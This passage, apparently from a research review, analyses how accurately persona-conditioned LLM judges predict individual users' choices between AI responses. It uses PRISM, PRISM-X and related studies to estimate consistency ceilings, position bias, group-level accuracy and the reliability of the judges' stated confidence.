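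That test used the same kind of fixed representations as the one on PRISM, and compared the personal terms with a pooled model rather than with an actual vote. None of the studies of prompted judges described so far used Community Alignment. Anyone who tests a prompted judge on it should report the size of each majority, because with four responses to choose from, the most popular may have the support of only three or four people out of ten.

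## The judge against the user's own consistency

The consistency of a user's own choices limits how accurately a judge can predict them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this consistency in a study where 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. This happened in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called the response "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better".

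These figures are rough. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68.0% is about ±11 points, and more if the ten people differ in how consistent they are. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer apparently counted as a disagreement, so they might have agreed with themselves a little more often if they had been forced to choose. Even so, a judge that scores 65% on pairs like these may be doing well.

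### How high a perfect judge could score

A perfect judge could match a user's answers more often than the user repeats them, although testers usually treat this repeat agreement as the upper limit. When a person answers twice, either answer may be a slip, whereas a judge that always predicts what the person usually prefers is wrong only when the one answer it is checked against is a slip.

Suppose that on every pair the person picks the response they usually prefer with probability *p*, independently each time. Their two answers agree if both are the usual choice or neither is, so the repeat agreement is

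*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A judge that always names the usual choice is right with probability *p*, and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

If *a* is 0.68, *p* is 0.80, so the judge would predict a user's choice correctly 80% of the time even though the user makes the same choice again only 68% of the time.

That calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard for the person. At the other extreme, the person is certain about some pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Agreement of 68% then means that they are certain about 36% of pairs. A perfect judge gets those right plus half of the others, which is 36 + 32 = 68%. The ceiling lies between the values for these two extremes.

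| Initial preference | Repeat agreement | Range for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 58.6% | 59% to 71% |
| All pairs | 68.0% | 68% to 80% |
| Much better | 73.9% | 74% to 85% |

Both calculations treat the two answers as independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the agreement is too high, and so is the ceiling estimated from it. If they change their minds between sessions, the ceiling is too low for a judge that predicts the first answer.

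PRISM recorded each judgment once, and the participants who returned for PRISM-X judged new models, so users' agreement with their own earlier choices can't be measured for filtered PRISM. The trained judge P-GenRM scored 68.1% on those pairs, so the highest accuracy a judge could reach there is at least about that, unless some answers leaked into P-GenRM's input.

### Asking again and asking differently

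Inconsistent answers mean different things depending on how a question is repeated, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) defines a separate measure for each kind of repetition. If people answer the same question differently at a later time, they may never have had a real opinion. If their answers change with the framing, they are probably constructing a preference on the spot. If their answers change when the order of the two responses is swapped, they may be misunderstanding the task or settling for the first acceptable response.

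Changing the format, for example from scores to direct choices, usually lowers agreement further because the two formats draw attention to different things. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), people who score one response at a time can miss subtle differences because they have nothing to compare it with. Direct choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and can depend on which other responses are available.

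The scoring format can have a very large effect on the preferences people express. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs, and the two sets of scores implied different preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons. Because this figure compares two sets of annotations in which ties were possible, it is more a warning about mixing formats than an upper limit on how well a judge can predict any one person's preferences.

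Ceilings measured on other kinds of question don't apply to pairwise accuracy either. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset for building simulations of individuals, reports that people's repeated answers matched their earlier ones with an average accuracy of 81.72% across 17 tasks. But its measure gives partial credit for numerical answers close to the earlier ones, so the figure would be much too high for that ceiling.

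The most useful ceiling for the judge comes from having users repeat a random sample of the test pairs some days later, in the original format but with the two responses swapped in half of the pairs. Measuring agreement of around 68% to within ±3 points takes about 930 repeated pairs, and more if each person repeats many.

### How PRISM-X compared people with GPT-4o

PRISM-X allows a much larger comparison between a judge and users' own consistency. In September 2025, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to talk to four Llama models without knowing which was which. The first was an off-the-shelf model. Kirk and colleagues had fine-tuned the second on everyone's pooled PRISM choices, and the third on the same choices plus a learned representation of each participant. The fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt.

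Each participant completed four trials on different kinds of topic. In every trial they wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked the conversations from best to worst, and rated each from 0 to 100.

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o take each participant's place, prompting it with the person's written profile from 2023 but none of their past choices. The age of the profiles was probably not a serious problem, since 92% of participants agreed that their old wishes still represented them.

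GPT-4o ranked conversations under two conditions. In the first, it read the participant's four conversations and ranked them. In the second, it received the same instructions about the subject as the participant, held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those. The comparison covers 1,855 trials by 497 participants and excludes trials in which a model failed to respond.

The main measure is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four models form six pairs. If the two rankings put *C* of those pairs in the same order and *D* in opposite orders, then

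*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / 6

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 on average when the rankings are random. If a participant ranks four models A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them B, A, C, D, they disagree about the order of A and B but agree on the other five pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Without ties, *C* and *D* add up to six, and the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + *τ*)/2, which is the pairwise accuracy used for other judges. A tied pair counts as half right.

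To measure how consistent participants were with themselves, Kirk and colleagues turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking they gave in the same trial.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairwise agreement | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 55.5% | 32.3% |
| The population's order, for everyone | about 0.18 | about 59% | about 33% |
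| GPT-4o reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 78.5% | 68.8% |

When GPT-4o read the participant's conversations, it scored 11 points above chance, which is 39% of the 28.5-point gap between chance and the participant's own consistency. After its own conversations, the share was 19%. On naming the favourite, the shares were 34% with the participant's conversations and 17% after its own.

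### What the 0.57 does and does not measure

Participants gave their ratings just after their rankings, so they could remember their decisions. They might have agreed with themselves less if they had ranked the same conversations again a week later. But the change of format could have lowered agreement, and small differences between ratings can easily reverse a pair. A perfect judge could also do better than 0.57, for the same reason that it could beat repeat agreement. If ratings and rankings were equally noisy and their errors independent, a perfect judge could agree with the participant on up to 88% of pairs, and GPT-4o's 61% would then cover only 29% of the distance from chance to that limit.

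Other measures from the same experiment would give very different ceilings. Participants' ratings and the amounts they said they would pay for each model agreed on the favourite 72.3% of the time. But their stated favourite matched the one suggested by their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, in only about 30% to 39% of cases. GPT-4o's 40.1% would exceed a ceiling based on behaviour.

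A target of 0.57 is unfair for GPT-4o's own conversations, because GPT-4o had no access to the four conversations the participant ranked. One of those may have contained a bad mistake or an unusually helpful answer. GPT-4o could at most predict which models the participant tends to like. A fairer ceiling would be how well a participant's rankings in the other three trials predict their ranking in the fourth, which a tester could calculate from the released data.

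The simulated conversations may also have been a poor substitute for real ones, since GPT-4o was more flattering and wrote more polished messages than the participants did. But giving it the participant's real opening message didn't help, and it still named the right favourite about 32% of the time.

### The same ranking for everyone

A simple baseline is to always predict the most popular model, the individually fine-tuned one. Participants picked it in 31.8% of opening turns, but GPT-4o was asked to predict the final rankings, which need a separate baseline.

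The published regression results are enough to estimate how often a judge would be right if it always named the most popular model. In trials without errors, the odds of coming first, relative to the off-the-shelf model, were 1.66 for the individually fine-tuned model, 1.58 for the one fine-tuned on pooled choices and 0.81 for the one with a description in its prompt. The individually fine-tuned model therefore came first in about 1.66/(1 + 1.66 + 1.58 + 0.81), or 33%, of these trials. GPT-4o was right 32.3% of the time after its own conversations, which is no better than naming that model every time.

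The same can be done for whole rankings. Kirk and colleagues estimate how often each model would beat each of the others. The estimates range from 51% for one fine-tuned model against the other to 65% for the most popular model against the least popular. Someone who gave the population's order in every trial would rank about 59% of pairs correctly on average, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.18. GPT-4o did clearly worse than this after its own conversations, and only about 2 points better when it read the participant's conversations.

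GPT-4o, when given the participant's conversations, closes about a tenth of the gap between this baseline and the participant's own consistency on pairs, and a fifth on favourites. The baseline has an advantage because it uses the experiment's results and each model's identity, while GPT-4o was given only anonymous conversations. But anyone who has already run such an experiment has that information too.

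Unlike the earlier sections, these figures don't measure the gain from adding a profile. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o a profile in every simulation they report, including those in the appendix, so there is no judge without one for comparison. GPT-4o may well have scored nearly as high without a profile, since participants tended to rank longer, more specific and more flattering conversations first, and GPT-4o's rankings favoured much the same qualities when it read their conversations.

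### Right about the population, wrong about the person

GPT-4o was far better at predicting how the population would rank the models. Kirk and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the human rankings to estimate each language model's probability of coming first, then did the same with GPT-4o's rankings. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the participants' conversations and at 0.98 when it had conversations of its own.

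This is possible because errors about individuals cancel out. Suppose 59% of people prefer model A to model B, and a judge names A for a random 59% of them. The judge reproduces the population's split but agrees with a given person only 0.59² + 0.41², or 52%, of the time. A judge can therefore give the right average over 1,855 trials while predicting individual preferences little better than a coin flip.

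The correlations are also weaker evidence than their size suggests, because each rests on just four models, two of them clearly more popular than the others. With the participants' conversations, GPT-4o put the top two in the wrong order despite a correlation of 0.99. That mistake is minor, since the difference between them in the human rankings was not statistically significant, but it shows that a judge with a high correlation can still pick the wrong winner between two similar models. A developer could reasonably use such a judge to learn which of several quite different systems people prefer, but not to produce preference labels for individual users.

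### Position bias

GPT-4o's rankings also depended heavily on the order in which it received the conversations. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so the conversation in each position should have ranked first about 25% of the time.

| Ranked best | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o reading participants' conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

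The prompt included an instruction not to let the order of the models bias the ranking, but this evidently had little effect. After its own conversations, GPT-4o named the first model as the favourite in 44.9% of trials, though the participant's favourite could have been first in only about 25%. It therefore picked the first model wrongly in at least about 20% of trials. When it read the participants' conversations, it did so in at least about 9%.

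Randomising the order prevents this bias from favouring any one model across the whole experiment, which is why it didn't distort the population's ranking. Position still adds noise to the individual rankings, though. To reduce that noise, a tester can have the judge rank the same conversations four times, with each one appearing once in every position, and average the ranks. The conversations don't need repeating.

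It is unclear how much accuracy a judge would gain from combining both orders of two responses. Doing so cannot help a judge that has no position bias, and it will not correct errors about what the user likes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, it left GPT-5.2's accuracy practically unchanged, at 57.9% compared with 58.1% for a single order.

### Newer models

Kirk and colleagues stress that their method is widely used but "relatively naive" and does not show the best that simulation can achieve. They tested GPT-4o, which was already an old model by late 2025, and their prompt asked for the ranking before the explanation, so the model did not reason in writing first. A current model given the user's past choices might do considerably better.

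The GPT-5.2 result in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is the closest available test of a newer model on real users' choices, and it is not encouraging. The judge saw each person's question, nine relevant facts from their ChatGPT history and recent life, and two responses, only one of which had been written with those facts. On the 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, GPT-5.2 picked the response they preferred 58.1% of the time. People repeated their own choices 73.9% of the time, so GPT-5.2 got about a third of the way from chance to their level of consistency. Always picking the response written without the facts would have scored 55.0%, and the difference between that and GPT-5.2's score is well within the margin of error.

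The judge seems to have treated personalisation as a sign of preference. With both orders combined, it chose the response that used the person's information in 67.2% of pairs, while the people did so in 45.0%. This difference alone accounts for at least 22 errors per 100 pairs. The risk is particularly high for persona-conditioned judges, because a response that mentions the user's job or hobbies looks like a good match for a profile that lists them.

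A small statistical model did much better, reaching 72.8%. A language model scored each pair on features such as length, headings and whether the response made unjustified assumptions about the user, and the statistical model learned from other participants how much weight to give each feature. Without the features that concern personal information, it still reached 67.0%, so most of its advantage over GPT-5.2 came from general tastes, especially for longer responses with more headings. The full model's 72.8% is close to the repeat agreement, but better prediction may still be possible, because that agreement comes from only 46 comparisons and a perfect judge could score up to about 85%.

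Newer models come closer to people's own consistency when they predict survey answers from much richer profiles. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

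| Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographics, Claude closed 57% of the gap between random guessing and the participants' own consistency, but only 5% of the gap between guessing the most common answer and that consistency. With the interview and survey answers, it closed 67% of the second gap, so a detailed profile can contain a lot of information about an individual.

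Park and colleagues also corrected for noise directly. On questions with ordered answers, the predictions correlated at 0.64 with participants' answers, while participants' own answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.76. To estimate how well the predictions match people's underlying views, they divided 0.64 by the square root of the product of the participants' reliability and Claude's reliability from one run to the next. The result was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect, so noise in people's answers explains only part of the gap between 0.64 and 1.

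These results may not carry over to choices between AI responses, because an interview about someone's life and opinions is less relevant to those choices. The same profiles did not improve predictions of participants' behavior in economic games played for real money. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone.

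## Users and topics on which the judge fails

A judge with an average accuracy of 60% might predict every user equally well, or it might predict some well and others no better than chance. A tester has to measure accuracy separately for individual users and groups to find out which is true. These figures are easy to misread because most users supply too few comparisons for a precise result.

The first choice is how to weight the average. Suppose ten heavy users contribute 90 pairs each and the judge gets 70% of them right, while 90 light users contribute ten pairs each and it gets 55% right. If every pair counts equally, accuracy is 62.5%. If every user counts equally, it is 56.5%, which is closer to what a typical user would experience. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use the second kind of average for their personalised reward model. The two are related by

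pair-weighted accuracy − group-weighted accuracy = Cov(*n*, *a*) / *n̄*

Here *n* is the number of pairs from a user or group, *a* is the accuracy on those pairs, and *n̄* is the average of *n*. The two averages therefore agree whenever *a* is unrelated to *n*, even if accuracy varies widely between users or groups.

Raw accuracy also doesn't show whether a profile helps a group. If a judge without profiles scores 68% for one group and 54% for another, the first group may make more common choices. If adding profiles raises these figures to 69% and 58%, the profiles help the second group more, although the judge still predicts the first group better. A tester should report both accuracy and the gain from profiles for each group.

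### Fifty clusters of PRISM users

Zhang and colleagues trained a judge, P-GenRM, that writes analyses of users' preferences. They sorted these analyses into 50 clusters by content, and the judge's accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 75.1% across the clusters, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The 17-point range suggests that the judge is much more accurate for some kinds of user than others, though Zhang and colleagues conclude that it performs consistently across large and small groups.

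The results don't establish either claim, because the clusters are small. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent pairs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 65%, this gives:

| Cluster | Pairs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 18 | 11.2 |
| 25th percentile | 63 | 6.0 |
| Median | 105 | 4.7 |
| Mean size | 155 | 3.8 |
| 75th percentile | 176 | 3.6 |
| Largest | 930 | 1.6 |

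If every cluster were of mean size, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.8 points, close to the observed 4.0. Most clusters are smaller than the mean, so the standard deviation due to chance is actually higher. Even if every cluster were as large as the largest in its size quartile, it would be about 4.3 points. The extremes are also about what chance would produce. Among 50 equally predictable groups with a standard error of 3.8 points, the lowest and highest would typically be near 57% and 74%.

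This calculation is approximate for two reasons. Averaging over repeated runs, as Zhang and colleagues do for their main results, removes some of the model's randomness and so reduces the spread expected by chance. But the cluster sizes add up to about 7,740, more than twice the 3,033 pairs in the test split. If the accuracies come only from test pairs, the clusters are smaller than they appear, and the spread expected by chance is larger. Real differences of a couple of points could still exist, but this breakdown can't reveal them.

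The clusters are more informative for comparing models. If every pair counts equally, the 8B version of P-GenRM leads a 70B pooled reward model by 1.9 points (65.3% against 63.4%). If every cluster counts equally, the lead grows to 4.6 points, because the pooled model drops to 60.6% while P-GenRM stays at 65.2%. The pooled model may have mostly learned the tastes of the larger clusters. This evidence is only suggestive, because equal weighting counts a cluster of 18 pairs as much as one of 930, and the clusters come from P-GenRM's own descriptions of users. The clusters also group people by inferred preferences, so a small cluster is not a demographic minority.

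### Finding the users a judge gets wrong

The judge's accuracy is even harder to estimate for individual users. With 22 pairs, the median per user in filtered PRISM, the standard error of the judge's accuracy on one user is about 10 points. The test split has 3,033 pairs from 378 users, or about eight each, which raises the standard error to about 17 points. A user on whom the judge scores 45% may therefore be no harder to predict than one on whom it scores 75%.

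Cai and colleagues tested a reward model that scores responses with two functions shared across users and weights them to fit each user's earlier choices. On unfiltered PRISM, its accuracy averaged 64.9% for users whose data had not been used in training, but only 37.9% for the worst-predicted tenth of them. They attribute such low scores to unusual or inconsistent preferences. But they selected the worst tenth using the same accuracy scores they reported, so the group necessarily includes users for whom accuracy was low by chance.

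It is possible to estimate how much luck contributes. These users had about six conversations each, and half of their data went to the test. PRISM conversations average 3.4 turns, so a typical user had about ten test turns. Suppose that each turn supplied one independent pair and that the model was 65% accurate for every single user:

| Users | Reported accuracy | Expected if all users are equally predictable |
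|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth | 37.9% | 37% |
| Worst fifth | 43.9% | 44% |
| Worst half | 53.2% | 53% |

Chance alone would reproduce the whole spread in accuracy across users. A judge that flipped a coin on ten pairs per person would score about 23% for the worst tenth of users, so accuracy below 50% for the worst users is not a sign of a special failure. This doesn't prove that all users are equally predictable, because the number of test pairs per person is an estimate, and if the true number is higher, chance would explain less of the spread.

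Cai and colleagues also tried to help these users by giving more weight in training to users the model predicted badly. Accuracy for the worst tenth of new users was 37.9% with this change and 37.2% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. If most of these users had low accuracy by chance rather than because their preferences were unusual, no training method could help them much.

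A better test is to split each user's conversations in half, identify the worst-predicted users from one half, and measure the judge's accuracy for those users on the other half. If accuracy returns to the average, the first result was noise. The same split works for groups defined by habits, such as people who usually choose the shorter response, or the frequent dissenters and "neutral" voters whom He and colleagues found hard to simulate.

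### Types of conversation

PRISM-X is the best available test of whether the judge's accuracy depends on the type of conversation. Its four trials covered the three types from the original PRISM study and a new one, in which participants discussed their emotional wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the types when GPT-4o read a participant's own conversations and ranked them (all *p* > 0.33).

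This test can rule out only fairly large differences between types. Each type accounts for about 460 of the 1,855 trials, so the margin of error on a difference between two types is about ±0.07 in Kendall's tau, or 3.5 percentage points of pairwise agreement. The judge could be 2 points worse on controversial subjects than on unguided ones without the test detecting it. GPT-4o also had the participant's profile in every trial, so we don't know how much the profile helped on each type.

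When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the four models, it predicted participants' rankings better in the emotional and values guided trials than in the unguided ones (both *p* < 0.05). In Kirk and colleagues' data, people's conversations varied most on emotional wellbeing, while GPT-4o's remained very similar from one simulated user to the next, so a closer match to participants' own conversations does not seem to explain the better predictions on that subject. With several comparisons and no stated effect sizes, the difference may be a chance result.

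The more serious problem was that GPT-4o's simulated conversations tended to be about policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, whatever the person's profile. Some subjects came up only in the human conversations, including abortion, Israel–Palestine, immigration to the UK and events after GPT-4o's training data ended. A test that relies on simulated conversations therefore leaves out some of the subjects on which users disagree most, and its accuracy figures don't reflect the omission.

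### Subjects unlike those in the user's history

A judge that relies on past choices may struggle when the user asks about something new. Someone who prefers short answers about recipes may want a long one about a medical diagnosis. *EpiPersona* tries to separate lasting preferences from those that belong to one conversation:

1. A language model encodes each past choice as a vector, following a prompt that asks for the stable preference behind it.
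2. The system replaces each vector with the nearest one in a shared set of 256. All users share this set, which should favour traits that recur across people and situations.
3. A second model takes the resulting codes and the current conversation, and writes a description of what the user probably wants here.
4. An ordinary LLM judge reads the description and picks a response.

The trained reward model compared earlier with pooled models is a variant of the system that scores the responses directly, without a written description. During training, the description writer learns to imitate explanations that Qwen3-235B produced after being shown which response the user had chosen. In the test, the description writer receives only the user's history and the current conversation. All test users are new to the system.

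| What the judge received | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Persona from PI | 54.0–57.5% | 56.6–57.2% |
| Persona from SynthesizeMe | 57.2–57.3% | 56.9–57.7% |
| *EpiPersona* description | 59.4% | 59.2% |

PI is another method in which a language model infers a persona from past choices. The ranges cover the two models that wrote the personas, and the margins of error are about ±1.3 points. *EpiPersona* adds about 3 points to the unconditioned judge. There is no control with a stranger's history, so some of this gain may come from general patterns among PRISM participants. Its lead over the best other persona in the table is modest, at 1.9 points with the GPT-OSS judge and 1.5 points with Llama.

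Adapting a persona to the conversation by prompting is evidently not easy. The GPT-OSS judge was 57.5% accurate with a fixed written persona. When language models rewrote that persona to suit the current conversation, the judge's accuracy was between 56.0% and 57.0%, which is no better and perhaps slightly worse.

To test the effect of new subjects, *EpiPersona* divides the comparisons by how similar the current conversation is to those in the user's history, as measured by an embedding model. All three methods, EpiPersona, SynthesizeMe and PI, did worse on dissimilar conversations. The reported drop is 0.043 for EpiPersona and 0.178 and 0.144 for the other two, but it is unclear from the text which of those two figures belongs to which method. The cutoff between similar and dissimilar conversations is not given.

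The paper gives no units for these drops, though it reports accuracies elsewhere as percentages. The drops cannot be percentage points, because they would be too small to produce the 6% lead that *EpiPersona* reports on dissimilar conversations. If they are fractions of one, accuracy fell by 4.3 points for *EpiPersona* and by 17.8 and 14.4 points for the two older methods. In that case, with equal numbers of similar and dissimilar comparisons, the older methods would have fallen from about 65% to about 49%, and *EpiPersona* would lead by roughly 7 points on the dissimilar ones. If they are instead proportional drops, accuracy fell by about 3 points for *EpiPersona* and by about 9 to 11 points for the older methods. Both readings fit the reported lead reasonably well, and in both the older methods lose far more accuracy.

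The drop in accuracy on comparisons dissimilar to a user's history may mean that a persona based on unrelated conversations doesn't help, and possibly hurts, since the judge scores about 56% overall without a persona. These comparisons may also be harder for any judge, for example because users with short histories have fewer chances of a close match. *EpiPersona* doesn't report the judge's accuracy on them without a persona. Running that test on the same split would show how much of the drop comes from the history. A tester should do this before using a judge on subjects that its users have not discussed before.

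### Country, religion, age and other groups

No one seems to have published a persona-conditioned judge's pairwise accuracy on PRISM or Community Alignment broken down by country, language, religion, politics, age or detailed subject. PRISM has the data for most of these breakdowns, including religion, but its profiles do not record political affiliation.

Such a test would have limited precision. PRISM users supply about 41 pairs each before the taste and disagreement filters. Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size calculations, the margin of error on the gain would be about ±2 points for the 118 participants born in Africa and ±3 for the 50 born in the Middle East. Since demographic profiles usually add between 0 and 2 points, the test could detect serious harm to one of these groups but not a modest difference between them. With so many possible groups, a tester should also choose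 the important ones in advance.

Different groups of users in PRISM ask different questions, so if a judge does worse for older users, the reason may be their age or the subjects they raise. Checking how accurate a judge is for the same group without the users' profiles helps to separate the two, and comparing groups within one type of conversation helps further.

Occhipinti and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether profiles harm minorities. They had 23 models rate single texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, then measured how closely each model's predicted ratings matched those of a demographic group, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.25 on that scale is equivalent to moving every rating by one step on the five-point answer scale.

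Even without a profile, instruction-tuned models matched White annotators better than Black annotators, by 0.047 on average. Telling the models that an annotator was Black worsened the match by another 0.033. Profiles did the most harm on offensiveness ratings, where the match fell by 0.074 for Black annotators, 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.087 is equivalent to moving about a third of the predicted ratings one step further from the true ones. Larger models did not benefit more from profiles than smaller ones. On politeness, profiles did not reduce accuracy for any minority group. Before instruction tuning, profiles generally improved the models' accuracy for every group.

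The likely cause is stereotyping. Black annotators rated comments as slightly more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a 0-to-1 scale, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost average, yet saying the annotator was a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. A profile can also help for the wrong reason. The models underrated politeness for everyone, and profiles tended to raise their ratings, which improved the match even though only 5 of the 11 profiles moved ratings in the direction the group actually differed. A gain for one group is therefore weak evidence that a judge understands that group, unless another group's profile helps less for that group.

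This harm may not occur when a judge chooses between AI responses. If a profile makes the judge rate both responses as more offensive by the same amount, its choice stays the same. Errors are more likely when one response is blunt and the other cautious, because a judge that overestimates how easily women or Black users take offence will choose the cautious one too often. A tester can check for this by comparing how often the judge picks the more cautious response for a group with how often the group's members pick it.

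Evidence by country is even less direct. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares models' and people's answers to questions about social norms and personal choices in described situations. Averaged across models, personas slightly reduced the error for India and the United States, made almost no difference for Brazil, and tended to increase the error for the United Kingdom and South Africa. The effect also varied by model, with error falling for Qwen and OLMo and rising for GPT, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. Because the study compares response rates on survey questions, it provides little evidence about which country's users a judge would serve worst when comparing two AI answers.

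*PALMs* (2026) comes closer because it trains a separate model for each of five countries on choices from Community Alignment, but it evaluates the models on personality, cultural norms, values and morality instead of on held-out choices. It also illustrates how weighting groups equally can make an average less precise. Its cultural norms test has 1,169 items for the United States and only 59 for India. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error would be 1.9 points if each country counted equally, compared with 1.1 if each item did. Weighting countries equally keeps the American results from dominating the average but makes it depend heavily on a few dozen items from India and Brazil.

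Community Alignment could be used to test the judge directly by language, because Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected conversations in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Where people from different groups evaluated the same responses, a tester could compare the judge's accuracy and gain across groups without the differences in subject that complicate the comparison in PRISM.

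## Using the judge's stated confidence to decide which labels to keep

A tester who can't tell in advance which users or topics a judge will get wrong can use the judge's certainty ratings, from 1 to 100, and drop every label rated below a threshold. The tester then reports both the accuracy of the remaining labels and the share kept, because most judges would do well if they answered only the easiest questions.

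Dong and colleagues were the first to test this on persona-conditioned judges. They set the threshold by hand at 80 for all four of their models. On PRISM, with nine demographic facts in the profile, the results were:

| Judge | Share of pairs kept | Accuracy, kept | Accuracy, dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12% | 90.0% (108 of 120) | 70.3% (612 of 871) |
| Command R+ | 15% | 89.3% (133 of 149) | 68.9% (587 of 852) |
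| Llama 3 70B | 76% | 75.2% (570 of 758) | 62.5% (150 of 240) |
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 67.3% (520 of 773) | 59.5% (135 of 227) |

The paper reports 90.8% accuracy on the pairs GPT-4 was confident about, but 108 of 120 is 90.0%. Either figure covers only an eighth of the data and has a margin of error of about ±5 points. GPT-4's accuracy rose with its stated certainty across most of the scale, from 64% at ratings around 50 to 69%, 77%, 90% and then 94% at ratings around 90.

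Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 reported high confidence too often. On OpinionQA, the dataset of American survey answers, GPT-3.5 reported high confidence in 97% of its predictions but was no more accurate on those than on the rest. In another test, where the judge had to identify which of two essays a person had written, Llama 3 reported high confidence in 94% of cases and was right in half of them.

Comparing judges at the same confidence threshold is crude because they use the scale differently. Llama 3 was about 95% accurate on the few PRISM pairs at the very top of its confidence range, so a stricter cutoff would have selected a small, reliable set for it too. Plotting each judge's accuracy against the share of labels kept is better than applying a cutoff of 80 to all of them.

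### What a high rating reflects

The prompt reserves ratings above 80 for direct, explicit evidence in the profile, so a judge that follows it should give fewer high ratings when the profile is shorter. Dong and colleagues' runs with partial profiles, including the religion run from their preprint, test whether GPT-4 gives fewer high ratings in that case.

| Profile given to GPT-4 | Confident on PRISM | Of these, correct | Confident on OpinionQA | Of these, correct |
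|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 120 | 108 | 480 | 385 |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 115 | 104 | 239 | 199 |
| Religion only | 92 | 81 | 10 | 4 |
| Ethnicity only | 0 | – | 21 | 16 |
| Education only | 0 | – | 26 | 25 |
| Location only | 0 | – | 0 | – |

On OpinionQA, GPT-4's confidence fell as it was given less of the user's profile. It gave high confidence ratings to 480 of roughly 3,000 answers with the full profile, half as many with three facts, and almost none with one. This supports Dong and colleagues' view that a low rating can indicate that a profile has too little relevant information.

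On PRISM, by contrast, GPT-4 was given only the user's religion and still rated 92 pairs above the threshold, getting 88% of them right. Some PRISM conversations are about religion, but probably not enough to explain 92 confident answers. More likely, GPT-4 gave high ratings because one response was clearly better, regardless of what was in the prompt about the profile.

The two datasets differ in what the judge can use besides the profile. The options in a survey question are opinions, and neither is better written or more accurate than the other, so without a useful profile the judge can only guess which opinion is more common. On PRISM, the judge can often rely on the difference in quality between the two responses, which is also how Dong and colleagues explain the stable ratings.

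Command R+'s results are further evidence that high confidence ratings on PRISM do not simply reflect how much the profile reveals about the user. When Dong and colleagues cut the profile given to the model from nine facts to three, the number of pairs it judged with high confidence rose from 149 to 305, and its accuracy on those pairs fell from 89% to 74%.

GPT-4 was confident about no PRISM pairs in the published single-fact runs. On their own, these runs suggest that its ratings do depend on the profile, contrary to the evidence above, but their implausibly low accuracy makes them doubtful evidence. An appendix to the published version also still states that certainty on PRISM changed only minimally with fewer facts, which is true of the religion run but false of the runs that replaced it. Asking the judge to rate its certainty on the same pairs without a profile would settle the question,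 but Dong and colleagues report no such ratings.

*APM* (2026) describes a similar confusion in a related task, where gpt-oss-120b rated how well responses were personalised and its ratings partly followed their general quality. Giving the judge a user profile reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Strangers who read the same profiles

The crowd workers who predicted 300 OpinionQA answers from respondents' profiles, and whose majority vote was about as accurate as GPT-4, also rated their certainty on the same scale. Splitting the answers by certainty gives:

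| Predictor | Accuracy, confident | Accuracy, other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.2% (38 of 48) | 59.1% (149 of 252) |
| Majority of three workers | 71.4% (30 of 42) | 62.0% (160 of 258) |
| Individual workers | 64.4% (94 of 146) | 58.7% (442 of 753) |

In Dong and colleagues' data, GPT-4's certainty rating separates its better predictions from its worse ones, with a gap of 20 points and a margin of error of about ±13. The samples are too small to support their conclusion that GPT-4 surpasses people on the high-certainty items, because its 7.8-point lead over the majority has a margin of error of about ±18 points. GPT-4 and the workers were also confident about different items, so GPT-4's may have been easier.

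The comparison gives a tester some reason to use GPT-4 in place of strangers reading the same profile, but not in place of the users themselves. The strangers were a weak standard, since any two of them agreed on only about 60% of answers. The test also covered survey questions, where the judge's confidence seems to depend on the profile. Nobody ran the same comparison on PRISM, where the judge's confidence may depend on something else.

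### The disagreement that filtering removes

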